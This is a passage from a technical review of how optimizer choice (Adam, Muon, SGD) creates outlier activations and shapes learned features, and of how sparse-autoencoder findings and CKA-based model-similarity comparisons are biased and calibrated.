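| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary attention | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam, a separate normalization scale per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The first five models modify attention so that a head can attend to nothing, and their normalization step uses one scale for all coordinates. If either change is undone, OrthoAdam no longer prevents outliers. Adam is therefore one of several causes, each sufficient on its own. A researcher who changed only the optimizer in a standard transformer would still see outliers and might wrongly conclude that the optimizer played no part.

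Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same at a larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They used Muon, an optimizer that works on whole weight matrices. It factors the averaged gradient as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction, and steps along $UV^\top$, which gives all directions equal strength. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon. That Muon run still used Adam for the embeddings, and removing Adam there too lowered kurtosis to 361. The full recipe used Adam for the embeddings again but added a single normalization scale and extra matrices next to the embeddings, which lowered kurtosis to 0.04.

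The model without outliers was about as capable as the Adam model, averaging 41.4 on ten benchmarks against 41.5. Park and colleagues found that it also still had attention sinks, in which a head with nothing relevant to read puts most of its attention on the first token. The two models had therefore learned the same behavior with different internal values, although some researchers had thought that this behavior caused the largest activations.

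### Features that another optimizer strengthens or weakens

Changing the optimizer can also change what a network relies on. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers have paid too little attention to such effects and too much to speed.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that depended on the digit, so a network could use either the shape or the pixel. To see which it used, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The networks were trained on the same images, but the one trained with SGD used the shape more often and the one trained with Muon used the pixel more often.

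In simplified networks, SGD learns the strongest pattern first and weaker ones later, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed. SGD therefore isn't always the safer choice. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger pattern, and networks trained with Muon were better than those trained with SGD at recognizing digits without the pixel.

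Their second task had seven input sources and seven output sources, all using the same underlying rule, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both networks fit the training data perfectly. The SGD network learned one shared representation and handled the other combinations correctly, while the network trained with simplified Muon memorized the combinations it had seen. If the shared representation formed in every SGD run, a researcher who varied only the seed could easily conclude, mistakenly, that any network trained on the task would learn it.

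Ruan and colleagues judged Muon more favorably in image classifiers and language models. Networks trained with it learned features that held up better on corrupted inputs and transferred better to new tasks, and their activations spread more evenly over the available dimensions. Dragutinović and colleagues also saw activity spread over more dimensions, but in their task it was a sign of memorization. The two groups disagree about when Muon's features are better, but both found that the optimizer affects which features a network learns.

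### In the model or only in the SAE

Outlier coordinates are structure, visible in the activations without training an SAE. They are also a product of how the model was trained, since Park and colleagues could get rid of them without making the model noticeably worse. A latent that points along one would describe this model correctly, but it might not represent anything the model had to learn from the text. Kaul and colleagues suspect as much, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input.

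*S2D* (2026) argues that a network's dominant directions carry meaning and that the optimizer contributes mainly their extreme size. If so, changing the optimizer might change how strongly a latent fires without changing its meaning.

A real property of the model can also produce artifacts in the SAE. Simon and colleagues found that large, nearly constant coordinates leave many latents dead from the start. Adam may therefore indirectly cause dead latents by giving the model these outlier coordinates.

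SAE training has its own optimizer, often Adam, as in Lim and colleagues' runs. The SAE stores its weights in the model's coordinates, so Adam could pull latents toward individual coordinates even if the model's features had no tendency to align with them. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features line up with outlier coordinates, which could come from the model's optimizer or the SAE's.

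A simple test could show whether the alignment comes from the model or from the SAE's optimizer. A researcher would apply a random rotation to the activations, train the SAE on them, and rotate its dictionary back. The latents should then point along the original coordinates if the alignment comes from the model, and along the rotated ones if it comes from the optimizer.

### Similar inputs make networks look alike

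Two models trained on different text still have to process the same inputs when a researcher compares them, and this alone can produce agreement. Suppose each network consists of one random linear layer $W$ with 1,000 outputs, whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/1,000. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Wx)\cdot(Wx')\big]=x\cdot x'.$$

For input vectors of length one, the typical error is at most about 0.045. Both networks therefore place similar sentences close together and unrelated sentences far apart, although they share no weights and have learned nothing. They will appear nearly identical on a measure that compares similarities between inputs.

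Random-network controls can show how much agreement the inputs produce. Another option is to use regression to remove the effect of shared input statistics. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) cites a method by Cui and colleagues (2022) that does this.

### Calibrating the comparison

Gröger, Wen and Brbić studied the role of chance by re-examining the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared model of the world. Some of the evidence for it came from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how well the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network match those in another.

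CKA is biased upward when a network is wide and the sample is small. For two independent sets of normally distributed activations, with $n$ inputs and $d$ dimensions each, a short calculation puts the usual linear version at about

$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, the score would be 0.2 for networks with 256 dimensions and 0.8 for networks with 4,096, even though the two sets are unrelated in both cases. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their bias is smaller. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, and deeper models offer more chances for a high one.

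Gröger and colleagues correct both biases by shuffling. They keep one model's activations in order, randomly reassign the other's to different inputs, using the same reordering for every layer, and recompute the best score over all layer pairs. They repeat this many times to estimate the scores expected by chance. They then adjust the observed score $s$ with the formula used earlier for the matched cosines, $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. Here, though, the baseline $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and negative results are set to zero.

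Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with $\tau=0.30$, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with $\tau=0.45$. The calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the calibrated score falls with model size even though the raw score rises.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, compared on 1,024 matched images and texts, calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which is measured after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Both drops are large, but some correlation remains.

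Agreement about neighbors held up much better. Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap is the fraction of each input's ten closest inputs that are the same in both models. The overlap expected by chance is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of width. The correlation between overlap and capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were close to each other, but not on how close they were.

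However, calibrating against shuffled pairs does not remove the effect of the inputs. Shuffling breaks the link between each image and its text, so the shuffled baseline lacks any agreement that the two models got from similarities among the inputs, and the calibrated score would count that agreement as real. Every pair of models received the same inputs, so the inputs alone can't explain why agreement grew with capability, but better models may preserve more of the similarities among the inputs.

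### Neighbors, distances and directions

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge locally but not globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that their local measure ignored distances while their global ones used them. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs using links with the smallest total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two models share. After the same calibration, agreement on this measure was robust and generally rose with capability.

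This measure is partly local. When no two distances are equal, the tree links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up more than half of the tree. So part of the agreement may be the local kind that Gröger and colleagues had already found.

You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. Agreement fell, and its rise with capability flattened, both locally and globally. Their stricter settings are very demanding. At the setting they call moderate, a 1% mismatch reduces a link's weight to 0.37, and a 10% mismatch makes it negligible. Separately trained networks are unlikely to match that closely, so the results at the more tolerant settings are better evidence of how alike the models are.

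Even perfect agreement on neighbors and distances would not show that two models share SAE features. Rotating all of a model's activations together preserves both, but an SAE might find different directions afterward if nothing in the data favors one set of axes. Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions recur, but they treat the resemblance to Gröger and colleagues' work as only an analogy, because the neighbors in that work are inputs rather than directions in a dictionary.

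### What each change rules out

| What changes in the model | What it rules out as the cause of a recurring feature | What could still cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | An accident of one model's random start | The optimizer, the architecture, the training text |
| Optimizer | Per-coordinate scaling, or the order in which one optimizer learns patterns | The architecture, the training text |
| Architecture | A particular attention rule, normalization step or layer design | The optimizer, the training text |
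| Corpus | Peculiarities of one collection of text | Regularities found in nearly all text, the optimizer, the architecture |

None of these changes affects how the SAE is trained or which inputs a researcher uses to compare its latents, so the SAE training or the choice of inputs could still produce the agreement in every row. A partial change to the model can also leave artifacts in place. Park and colleagues' first Muon run still used Adam for the embeddings, and most of the outliers remained.

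Vision and language models differ in architecture, data and training task, so agreement between them is harder to dismiss as an artifact. But a feature that recurs only among language models may still be real, since some properties of text have no counterpart in images.

Park and colleagues trained their Adam and outlier-free models on one trillion tokens each and released checkpoints, so a researcher could test SAE features directly by training SAEs on both models and matching latents by the tokens on which they fire. Latents found in both models could not depend on outlier coordinates. Latents found only in the Adam model would be harder to interpret, because the two models also differ in their normalization and embeddings. Some latents would also fail to match even between two models trained in the same way, and comparing the Adam model with a second one trained from a new seed would show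 how many.
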